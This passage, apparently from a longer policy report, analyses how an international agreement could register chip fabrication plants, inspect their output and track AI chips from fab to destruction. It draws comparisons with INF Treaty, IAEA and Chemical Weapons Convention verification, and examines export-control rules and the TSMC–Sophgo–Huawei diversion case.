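Domestic plants could still be useful for making monitors. In Cankaya's system, each side needs processors that it trusts, but its rival does not have to trust them. The simplest of these, which compute hashes and compare results, could probably be made with an older process, so the United States could order its own from GlobalFoundries and China from SMIC. Cankaya warns that even the parts that turn light into data contain complex processors, and that securing their supply can take a national security agency years. A country without suitable plants would have to trust an ally's chips or rely on inspectors from a country that has such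 plants.

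## Which production facilities would have to be registered?

Inspectors can test or monitor only the chips they know about, so an agreement needs a list of the plants that make new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a draft treaty from MIRI. Article VI would have a technical body monitor every plant "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. Any plant the body could not monitor would have to stop making them. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip plant to an annex.

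### The narrow points of the supply chain

Few facilities would have to be registered at the start of the chain, and many more at the end. The table combines figures from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), company announcements, and the draft. The numbers of testing and server assembly sites are rough.

| Stage | Main firms | Sites that matter | What is changing |
|---|---|---|---|
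| EUV machines | ASML | One main assembly site, in the Netherlands | China is trying to build its own |
| Logic dies (the processors) | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the most advanced production | Two or three plants for the process that most AI chips used in 2025 | TSMC is adding plants in Taiwan and Arizona; SMIC makes AI dies in China |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | A small number, mainly in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan | Chinese firms are developing their own |
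| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor well behind | A handful, mainly in Taiwan | TSMC planned to double its capacity in 2025 |
| Testing | Packaging companies and specialist testers | Dozens, mainly in Asia | Firms can add lines quickly |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro and others | Dozens, on several continents | Production moves with tariffs and demand |

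EUV machines would be the easiest to register. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024 to a few chipmakers that depend on its engineers to keep them running, so ASML should be able to locate nearly all of the machines from its service records. Chinese engineers have reportedly assembled an EUV machine, but it had not produced any chips by early 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

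A register limited to plants with EUV machines would miss most of China's AI chip production. SMIC makes 7 nm chips for Huawei with older lithography machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and wastes more dies. The register would therefore have to cover any plant that can reach a certain transistor density, whatever machines it uses.

The count of HBM makers may also be out of date. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend AI chips would use HBM of its own design, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is also developing HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten think a handful of companies still control enough of the chain that governments could halt production of new chips if monitoring failed. That is plausible for Taiwan and South Korea, but halting production in China would depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

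### Why the draft starts with memory and logic dies

The stages to monitor under Article VI are HBM fabrication, logic die fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Earlier materials, such as blank wafers and chemicals, go into every kind of chip, so counting them would reveal little about AI. HBM and large logic dies are the first products in the chain that clearly indicate AI chip production, and few plants can make them. If inspectors started counting only at the packaging plant, they would miss dies that had disappeared on the way there.

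Counting both memory stacks and finished chips also lets inspectors check one count against the other. Nvidia's B200 carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers report shipping 8.8 million stacks for the B200, and packagers report making a million B200s, then 800,000 stacks are unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. Breakage and stockpiles would explain part of such a gap, but a state trying to hide chips would have to falsify the records of companies in several countries.

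The draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more strictly than sales of AI chips. Member states could normally sell AI chips to each other, and the technical body would track the sales. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need a consensus of the agreement's executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that builds up a chip industry and then leaves the agreement could keep making chips for much longer. The council could also cap total annual production. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include export controls on fab equipment.

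### What a register entry would hold

The draft is more specific about data centres than about plants. Each state would declare the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the AI chips in its larger clusters, and update the list at least every 90 days. A comparable entry for a fab might look like this:

| Field | What the operator declares | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
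| Site | Address, owner, production buildings | Satellite images, land and building records |
| Process | Each manufacturing process the plant can run | Types of machine installed |
| Capacity | Maximum wafers per month for each process | Number and speed of the slowest machines |
| Key machines | Model and serial number | Suppliers' delivery and service records |
| Customers | Each designer, its ultimate owner and its products | Company registries, sanctions lists, tax records |
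| Output | Wafers started, working dies, scrapped dies | Packagers' receipts, HBM shipments |
| Planned changes | New lines, machine orders, closures | Suppliers' order books, construction permits |

Output is the hardest field to verify because it depends on yield. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 large dies on each. At a yield of 70 per cent, it makes 420,000 working dies. If the operator reports 69 per cent instead, 6,000 working dies go unreported every month, more than enough for one of the 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart worry about. Real yields vary by more than a percentage point, so a monthly total would not expose the underreporting. The register would need test results for each wafer, and inspectors would have to check them at the plant.

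Chipmakers guard their yields and customer orders closely because a competitor could use them to work out a company's costs and its customers' plans. TSMC served 522 customers in 2024 and made nearly 12,000 products, most of which have nothing to do with AI. An agreement could require a full registry entry only from plants that make AI chips, and a shorter one from plants that could make them but don't.

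The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already works in roughly this way. States declare plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals. For the more dangerous of the listed chemicals that have some industrial use, the declaration gives the plant's location, owner and capacity, the amounts it made, processed or consumed in the past year, and what it expects to do in the next. The state must declare any additional planned activity at least five days before it begins. States also submit a much shorter declaration for plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons, much as a fab that makes phone chips could switch to AI chips.

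The comparison is weaker for deciding what to count. A listed chemical has a fixed formula and can be weighed, but AI chips change every year, and their designers can adjust them to fall just outside a definition.

### What counts as an AI chip

Scher and colleagues define an advanced chip as one made with a 28 nm process or better, and an AI chip as an advanced chip designed mainly for AI or easily adapted to it. They acknowledge that AI chips can't be sharply separated from other chips. For data centres, they avoid this problem by requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, however its chips are classified. A fab operator can't apply this test because it doesn't know how many of its dies a customer will eventually connect.

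American export rules measure each chip by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The strictest controls on data-centre chips start at 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip also has high performance for its area. The lower limit is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones.

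Designers have worked around such thresholds before. The first version of the rules, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links, which it could sell in China. The government dropped the link-speed condition a year later. Nvidia then sold the H20, with a score of only 2,368 but more memory bandwidth than the H100, which made it well suited to running finished models. Newer rules cover memory bandwidth as well. Since January 2026, the United States has reviewed applications to sell chips to China case by case if the chips score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

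The presence of HBM would be a useful additional test, since phone chips do not use it. It is also easy to apply, because every HBM stack in production exceeded the American control threshold when the government set it, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). But some AI chips have no HBM. The American company Groq built one on a 14 nm process with all its memory on the die, and it scores about 6,000. The register should therefore include any chip that meets one of several tests, such as processing performance, memory bandwidth or the presence of HBM. This would include some graphics and laptop chips, whose makers would have extra paperwork.

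### The American foundry rule

The closest existing requirement to a register is a US rule for foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of export controls, introduced it in January 2025 after finding that foundries often could not tell what they were making. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that even with the file, the foundry can have difficulty working out how fast the chip will be. A customer could also order a die that looks harmless and have another company package it into something more powerful.

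The rule therefore relies on facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14 nm process or better is a restricted data-centre chip. The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies, or qualifies as "authorised" because it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent and agrees to supply information.
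- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The count covers all the dies in the package, so splitting a design into smaller dies does not lower it. It is estimated by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the process, so a customer can't lower it by claiming to have used fewer transistors. At an illustrative density of 140 million transistors per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors would fill about 214 square millimetres, a quarter of the area of an H100 die.

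This test is practical, but it does not fully separate AI chips from others. Apple's A17 Pro phone chip is below the limit, with 19 billion transistors, but its M3 Max laptop chip is above it, with 92 billion. Groq's chip is also below the limit, with about 27 billion, although its performance is above the export threshold. An attestation would remove the presumption for such a chip, but exporting it would still require a licence, so officials would still depend on someone reporting its performance correctly.

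The first lists named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 approved packaging and testing companies. Every quarter, foundries must report the restricted chips they sell for authorised designers, with the product names, quantities and a completed customer-vetting form. The form covers, for example, whether the designer is a genuine company or is on a sanctions list, and whether a freight company appears as the final destination. Foundries do not have to report sales for approved designers, so the reports leave out Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. The reports also do not cover a plant's machines or capacity.

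A newer, stricter rule, in force since 19 November 2026, removes both attestation routes for designers that are located or have a parent company in China or certain other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires a licence to ship a restricted chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this immediately affects Israeli designers, which can't qualify as authorised. Designers elsewhere can still use the attestation routes for chips below the transistor limits.

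After 31 December 2026, a company will count as an authorised chip designer for only 180 days while it applies for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this cut-off from April. The agency expected the extension to produce about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

The stricter rule has reportedly already caused delays. TSMC put several shipments to Chinese and other designers on hold while it checked their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), though TSMC has not confirmed this. An unnamed source in the report complained that the rule also affects chips for phones and self-driving cars. An international register with an equally broad presumption would need enough staff to clear such cases quickly.

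Other duties give officials a partial view of the plants themselves. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have needed annual US licences to bring controlled machines into their Chinese fabs since the end of 2025, according to SoylentNews. Companies that receive subsidies under the US CHIPS Act of 2022 must report on the projects they build with the money. They also agree to limit the expansion of their chip production in China for ten years, and must notify the Commerce Department of planned deals that would expand it. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion is for its plants in Arizona, so its project reports do not cover its much larger operations in Taiwan.

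### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The foundry rule followed a case in which TSMC had unwittingly supplied AI dies to Huawei. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, later ordered dies from TSMC. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip and found a die made by TSMC. It matched the design Sophgo had ordered. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

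Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government sources put the number at more than two million. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two such dies, so two million would make a million chips. The think tank also reported that about three-quarters of the chips survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. Each chip's nominal computing speed is about 79 per cent of an H100's, so together they would match roughly 590,000 H100s. By comparison, the smuggler in the Malaysian case moved 2,400 chips.

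In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. A summary of the story on the Dutch site Tweakers quotes an analyst who thought the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high for TSMC to take the order.

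A register of plants would not have prevented this. TSMC could have truthfully declared the fab, process, number of wafers and yield, and named Sophgo as the customer. Inspectors who checked the declaration against the plant's machines and test records would have found no discrepancies. The deception was about who the dies were for, which TSMC apparently did not know.

The foundry rule would have made the order much harder to place. A Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorised, and a package as large as the 910B's would probably have exceeded the transistor limit. But a front company in Taiwan or an allied country, with no visible Chinese owner, could have qualified as authorised just by filling in the forms. BIS acknowledges that Chinese companies have used intermediaries and shell companies to evade its controls. Requiring approval after 2026 is a sensible response because it lets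 officials investigate a designer's owners and history before accepting its claims.

Records from other parts of the supply chain could also have exposed the order. AI dies like these are of little use without HBM and advanced packaging. A designer that buys millions of them should be able to name the company supplying its memory, the plant doing the packaging and the customers for the finished chips. If Sophgo had been required to provide those names, officials who checked them with the companies might have noticed that the dies were going somewhere else.

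## What would inspectors do at a fabrication plant?

A register entry is only the operator's account of what a plant makes, so someone has to check it on site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could confirm that a fab makes no more than an agreed number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. They would have to count chips to guard against diversion, and examine what the machines print to guard against tampering. A fab's records are much more useful for counting chips than for checking designs.

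### Following an order through the plant

Every order produces records, from the customer's request to delivery. A state that controls the plant could falsify any of them, so inspectors need a second source for each, preferably one the state does not control.

| Record | What it proves | How a state could falsify it | What would expose the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Who asked for how many wafers of which design | A front company places the order, or the plant keeps a second order book | The designer's accounts; memory and packaging orders for the same chip |
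| Approved layout | The plant received the design that reviewers passed | Staff show inspectors the approved file and print from another | The hash of the file that the mask makers used |
| Masks | Which patterns the plant can print | An unlisted mask, or an approved label on an altered one | The mask makers' stock and machine records; a scan of the mask |
| Wafer starts | How many wafers entered production | Staff enter product wafers as test wafers | Deliveries of blank wafers; counts at the lithography machines |
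| Machine logs | Which mask and settings each wafer met, and when | Staff edit the log, or adjust the machine so that it logs false values | Inspectors' own sensors; use of power, gases and chemicals |
| Test results | Which dies work | Staff record good dies as failures | A retest of randomly chosen rejects |
| Scrap | What became of the rejects | Someone swaps good dies for worthless ones | A count of each wafer's rejects; supervised destruction |
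| Shipments | How many dies left, and for where | Extra parcels, or boxes that hold more than the label states | The packaging plant's receipts; searches at the exits |

Inspectors should follow this trail in both directions. They can trace a delivery of blank wafers forward to find out whether any went missing, and trace a finished chip back to find out whether it came from a wafer, mask or order that the plant never declared. Many chips carry a permanent record of their batch, their wafer and their position on it, which makes them easier to trace back.

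Inspectors would have much better second sources for TSMC than for SMIC. TSMC buys blank wafers from Japanese companies and EUV machines from a Dutch company, and the memory its dies need comes mostly from South Korean companies. The Taiwanese government could not easily make all of these companies lie. China is trying to replace foreign suppliers with its own, and each time it succeeds, another second source comes under the same government as the fab.

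Inspectors could also collect their own data. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) adapts methods from nuclear inspections to AI chips. He suggests that inspectors at fabs could measure production with instruments on the machines or their power supply, check what the plant buys, permanently monitor the exits, and compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms. He describes these measures to show that such a system is possible, not to recommend it.

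The lithography machines are a natural place for a counter, since every wafer returns to them many times. Suppose each wafer passes through an EUV machine 14 times. A thousand declared wafers would account for 14,000 passes, and 29 undeclared ones would add 406. But fabs sometimes strip a badly printed layer and print it again, which could also add a few hundred passes. To distinguish reprinting from undeclared wafers, the counter would also have to read each wafer's serial number.

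### Balancing the wafers

Wafers are easy to account for. The number in the plant at the start of a month, plus the number that enter during it, must equal the number that leave, are scrapped or are still in production at the end. The count should balance exactly, unlike a nuclear plant's books, which never do because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error.

Dies are harder because many of them don't work. A standard estimate of how many dies of area *A* fit on a wafer of diameter *d* is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A). The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the dies that the round edge cuts off. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 814 square millimetres, the size of an H100, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. Here is the balance for 1,000 wafers if the true yield is 70 per cent and the operator reports 68:

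| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| Working dies | 44,100 | 42,840 |
| Rejected dies | 18,900 | 20,160 |

The difference is 1,260 working dies. About 4,000 wafers would yield enough of them for a hidden cluster of 5,000 single-die chips.

Outsiders could not detect this lie statistically, because they don't know what the yield should be. It changes as engineers adjust the process. If they did know, a two-point gap would be obvious, since chance would move the yield of 63,000 dies by only about 0.2 percentage points if dies failed independently of one another. Other products from the same production line are a poor guide. In the simplest model, where defects fall on the wafer at random, a change from 70 to 68 per cent for the big die corresponds to a change of about a third of a percentage point for a phone chip of 100 square millimetres, which ordinary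 differences between designs could easily hide.

Inspectors therefore have to check the rejects. The wafer's geometry fixes the number of candidate dies, so if the operator hides 1,260 good dies, the books must show 1,260 extra rejects. The scrap then contains 18,900 dies instead of 20,160, and a count reveals the theft. Inspectors have to count each wafer separately, or the operator could make up the number with old failures. This is practical because a sawn wafer stays on a sheet of sticky film while a machine picks off the good dies and leaves the rejects in place. An empty space where the test results show a reject means that somebody took a die.

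If the good dies are still on the film, inspectors can find them by retesting the supposed rejects. In this example, 1,260 of the 20,160 rejects work, or one in 16, so a random sample of 47 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one working die. One could be an honest testing error, but several would be hard to explain. Some fabs send whole wafers to another plant for testing and sawing, so inspectors have to do all this there.

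Even dies that are correctly reported as rejects can be valuable. A complete H100 die has 144 cores, and Nvidia sells it with no more than 132 of them switched on, so that dies with a few faulty cores still pass. A die with 110 good cores might fail Nvidia's test for the top model and still be very useful to a state that cannot get chips any other way. The state could take such dies from the scrap without misreporting the yield.

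The fab therefore has to destroy the rejects in front of witnesses. Scher and colleagues include a similar rule for chips in data centres. Broken and surplus chips count as working until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. The same rule would suit dies. Baker would have inspectors attend the destruction, with cameras as a backup, or have old chips kept in storage until they are obsolete. Storage is a worse choice for a fab because the state could seize the stockpile. The rule would also need an exception for rejects that engineers study to find out what went wrong.

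A state could divert dies without misreporting the yield by running extra wafers. At 44 working dies per wafer, it would need 29 wafers to get the same 1,260 dies, slightly more than the 25 that a standard carrier holds. To misreport the yield, staff would have to alter test results across a thousand wafers, but a few people might be able to record 29 product wafers as test wafers. Inspectors should probably worry more about the extra wafers, and check every supposed test wafer against the masks that the machines used on it.

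### What the records show about tampering

Inspectors cannot find a backdoor by counting, so they would have to look for one directly, and the masks are the best place to start. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, which the plant keeps in locked storage, and the lithography machine records which one it loads. Inspectors with a list of approved masks and a camera in the storage area could notice an extra one. They would miss an altered mask with an approved label unless they scanned its pattern, and comparing that pattern with the approved layout involves the same difficulties as any design review.

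A change in processing is much harder to see. Each machine follows a recipe of times, temperatures, gases and doses. Engineers constantly adjust recipes to improve yield, so an inspector would see many changes and have little idea which mattered. An engineer could also recalibrate a machine so that it applied one dose and logged another. Baker notes that inspecting the chip-making machines might be considerably more difficult and disruptive than inspecting new chips, and might raise stronger concerns about secrecy.

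*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could take samples midway through production. They could then photograph the transistors before the fab buries them under wiring, which is an advantage over taking finished chips apart. Each sample would use up a wafer and show inspectors exactly how the fab builds its transistors. Inspectors would still have to match the pictures to the design, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open research problem.

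### Guarding the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provides a good example of permanent inspection at a working factory. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and went on assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors checked that no SS-20s left the plant among the SS-25s. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules.

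The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, kept the resident inspectors outside the fence. Up to 30 could stay at each plant. Large cargo had to leave by a single gate, and the site could have no more than two other exits, both with sensors. The host had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to be a banned missile. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold one. They could X-ray missile canisters and look inside them eight times a year.

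Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out of the 185-acre Magna plant, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors watched all those that left. At first they had only a tape measure and a measuring rod, and looked for cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the first stage of an American Pershing II missile. According to the same history, the Americans at Votkinsk needed about a year to install their basic equipment and longer to install their X-ray scanner.

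The scanner led to the most serious dispute. On 1 March 1990 the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile because it had not yet accepted that the machine was ready for use. The railcar waited under American observation until 9 March. Soviet officials then took it out without a scan, though they opened the canister for the inspectors, and two more missiles left that day with only a manual inspection. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the scanner was working, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans lost less than they might have because the treaty also allowed manual inspection. A fab agreement should also provide a second inspection method, and it should require shipments to wait while the two sides argue about an instrument.

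The INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying missile treaties, including the INF system. Russia later developed a missile that the United States judged to be a violation, but Baker thinks the United States probably discovered the missile before it gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage.

The main difference between fabs and missile plants is the size of what they make. The data tables in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* list the SS-20 missile's length as 16.49 metres and its weight in its canister as 42.7 tonnes. The 1,260 dies in the example above would weigh less than two kilograms and take up less than a litre. Inspectors would therefore have to search everyone and everything leaving the site, day and night, including small vehicles, parcels, spare parts, bins and lunchboxes.

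A missile inspector also knew that a single SS-20 at the gate was a violation. But a diverted AI chip is identical to a legal one, so finding it at the gate proves nothing unless the inspector knows how many chips the plant has declared. One advantage of fabs is that robots carry the wafers in closed boxes on overhead rails, so cameras would easily pick out a person holding one.

### Nuclear and chemical plants

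The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most experience counting a dangerous product inside civilian plants. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and film it. They also carry out design information verification, which the non-profit NTI describes as comparing a state's submitted plans with what inspectors see on site. The agency had 1,563 surveillance cameras and 24,800 seals in place, and was monitoring 137 facilities remotely, according to slides from a 2021 American Nuclear Society meeting.

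Baker found no case of a state diverting enough material for a bomb from a declared plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had plans to do so. The well-known failures involved undeclared plants. This record is encouraging for fab inspections, but few states have tried to cheat at a declared plant, so the safeguards have not been tested much.

Design checks would be more work at a fab than at a reactor. A reactor's layout changes little over decades, but a fab regularly adds, moves and replaces machines, so inspectors would often need new plans. Detectors can also pick up radiation from nuclear material through a wall or a container, but a die gives off no such signal, so inspectors would need to see it or X-ray it.

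Interruptions would also be more damaging at a fab than at a nuclear site. By November 2025, the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for five months, following military attacks on the country's nuclear sites that June (IAEA 2025). It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and Georgia Tech explains that once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras, inspectors lose the unbroken record they rely on for confidence. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month could make more than 400,000 large dies in each month without inspectors. When the inspectors returned, they could recount the wafers, but they would have to rely on the plant's own account of how many had passed through.

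Chemical companies worry about their secrets, as chipmakers do. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and lets the host protect its secrets through managed access. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, and have inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking samples for substances on the convention's lists. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

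These rules are sensible, but no member state demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work in a real confrontation. The restricted analysis would also be difficult to copy at a fab. A chemist can set an instrument to report only listed substances. The equivalent for a fab would be a sealed machine that scans a mask or a chip and reports only whether it matches the approved layout. Both sides would have to trust that machine, and its electronics would raise the same doubts as those of any other monitor.

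### How many inspectors, and at what cost

The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 sites, and they spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 11 days per site, according to its brochure IAEA *Safeguards*. Permanent monitoring takes far more people. Thirty resident inspectors at one plant, as at Votkinsk, would spend almost 11,000 days there a year. Teams of that size at 20 advanced fabs would require 600 people, not counting inspectors for memory and packaging plants. Finding them would also take time. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a review of the INF inspections by the US Congress's auditors, concluded that trained inspectors, escorts and linguists should be in place four to six months before a treaty takes effect.

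GAO found the full cost of the INF inspections hard to identify because agencies did not always account for treaty work separately and left out many salaries. The United States paid a contractor $1.8 million to supply up to 23 of its 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, and the housing for the Soviet team in Utah cost $1.6 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even adjusted for inflation, these sums are tiny by the standards of the chip industry.

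Lost production could cost far more than the inspectors themselves. Baker's cost estimates are for data centres, and for comparison he assumes that nuclear plants lose two days of production a year to inspections. If TSMC lost two days a year, it would forgo about $500 million at its 2024 revenue of roughly $90 billion. This figure is only illustrative, because no arms-control treaty has put foreign inspectors inside an advanced fab and there is no record of what they would disrupt. People are a major source of the particles that ruin chips, but customers and service engineers already enter clean rooms in protective suits. The INF protocol required inspectors to follow the site's regulations for "controlled environments" and required the host to supply the clothing. A trial at one plant whose owner agreed to it would provide better evidence than comparisons with missiles or reactors.

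### Inspecting without giving away secrets

Inspection could expose valuable secrets. Inspectors would learn a fab's recipes, yields and customers from its logs, and details of Nvidia's designs from scanning masks. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about TSMC's 2 nm process, so there is demand for such information. The information also matters to governments. The United States has tried for years to stop China from acquiring advanced chipmaking technology, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Chinese inspectors who learned how TSMC runs those machines could bring home much of the knowledge the restrictions are meant to protect.

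Inspectors could stay outside the plant, as they did at Votkinsk and Magna, but they would learn little beyond how much it ships. If they counted everything that left, including rejects sent to the crusher, they would not need the plant's own yield figures. But a state could secretly stockpile dies inside the fence, and the system would depend on nobody ever smuggling a two-kilogram parcel past the guards. Inspectors at the gate would also learn nothing about masks or processing, so they could not detect tampering.

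The plant could instead keep its logs under seal. Each machine would send its records to a locked store on the site, and inspectors would receive only their hashes, which would reveal any later change. Inspectors would open a log if the wafer count didn't balance or if a random draw selected it. This would protect most of the plant's secrets most of the time, but it would not detect false values that a machine had recorded from the start. Opening a log after a suspicious count would also amount to an accusation, and the host might refuse when inspectors most needed to see it.

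Inspectors from neutral countries would be less threatening than inspectors from a rival. But few people can interpret a fab's records, and most of those who can have worked for a chipmaker or one of its suppliers. The rival government would also have to rely on someone else's judgement. The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept that in the INF Treaty, which required each side's inspectors to be its own citizens. The treaty let the host reject individual candidates for the resident teams. The same rule would be useful at fabs if a government had reason to think a particular engineer was a spy.

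The last option is to let inspectors in but limit what they see. Under the INF protocol, an escort from the host country took any photographs inspectors requested, using a camera that printed a copy for each side. If a covered object was large enough to be a missile, the host had to prove that it wasn't, for instance by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object. A fab could similarly hide its control screens while inspectors counted wafers, read the labels on masks and watched rejects being destroyed. Inspectors couldn't check whatever stayed covered, so they would need the right to choose some of the covered items at random and have them examined in another way.

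A combination of these measures looks workable for counting a plant's output. Inspectors at the gates and the scrap bins would learn the plant's output and yields, which a competitor would like to know, but not how to make a chip. GAO's advice that contractors should have a chance to respond to proposals about their property applies here, since TSMC knows better than diplomats which disclosures would hurt it.

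Checking for tampering differs from counting chips because the evidence is in the masks and recipes that fabs keep secret. An inspector can't tell whether these have been secretly altered without examining them or trusting a machine to do so, and every limit on what inspectors can view gives a state another place to hide a change. Governments could plausibly agree to have their fabs' output counted long before they agreed to this kind of inspection. Until then, they would have to look for backdoors in finished chips or rely on separate monitors that they had made themselves.

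## How would a chip be followed from the factory to the end of its life?

A fab's records end when its chips leave for the packaging plant, and most diversion happens later. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise AI chips over mobile networks, notes that in recent smuggling cases investigators worked out the route months or years afterwards from shipping and payment records, with no reports from the chips themselves. A chip registry would record each AI chip's owner and location from the start, and every company that handled the chip would have to update the record.

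Proposals differ in how much a registry should cover. CNAS (2025) suggests that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would leave out the factory and sales within the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system that follows each new chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility, and normally forbids transfers to anyone outside the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would extend the record to the chip's destruction.

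### One chip's record

A registry that covered the whole life of a chip might work like this:

| Step | Who updates the registry | What they enter | What would trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Foundry | The die's wafer, its position and its test result | A missing die, or too many rejects |
| Packaging | Packaging company | A serial number for the package, linked to the die and its memory stacks | More dies received than packaged, scrapped or in stock |
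| Final test | Chip designer or its testing company | The chip's public key and a photograph of its seal | Two chips with one key, or a key that belongs to no known die |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Which chips are in which server | A chip that the registry lists somewhere else |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | New owner, destination and delivery date | No confirmation from the buyer by the deadline |
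| Data centre | Operator | Building, rack and the chip's first signed reply | No reply, or one that does not fit the address |
| Repair | Operator and repair company | Date of removal, fault and date of return | An overdue chip |
| Resale | Old and new owners | The same details as for the first sale | A seller who is not the registered owner |
| Destruction | Owner and a witness | Proof of identity, date and photographs | Any later message signed with the chip's key |

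Both companies would have to agree at each handover. A chip would stay on the seller's account until the buyer confirmed its arrival, so the seller would have a reason to chase a late delivery. This would also help track chips sent between companies for testing. C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies trade records, found that some chips had gone from Taiwan to Vietnam and on to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out that Vietnam's testing plants provide a good excuse for the shipments from Taiwan. A registry entry for a test would include a return date, so a chip sent on to Hong Kong would soon be overdue.

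A shell company can get around this by confirming receipt of the chips and then moving them without reporting the move. The registry's records would still agree with each other, so the error would go unnoticed until someone checked the chips themselves.

An operator could also divert chips through repairs, by reporting working chips as broken and having an accomplice at the repair company write them off. Meta attributed 148 interruptions of its Llama 3 training run to faulty GPUs. If each required a replacement, a cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate would send out about 6,000 a year, more than enough for a hidden cluster of 5,000. Officials could compare failure rates between data centres, but they would also have to inspect some of the supposedly broken chips.

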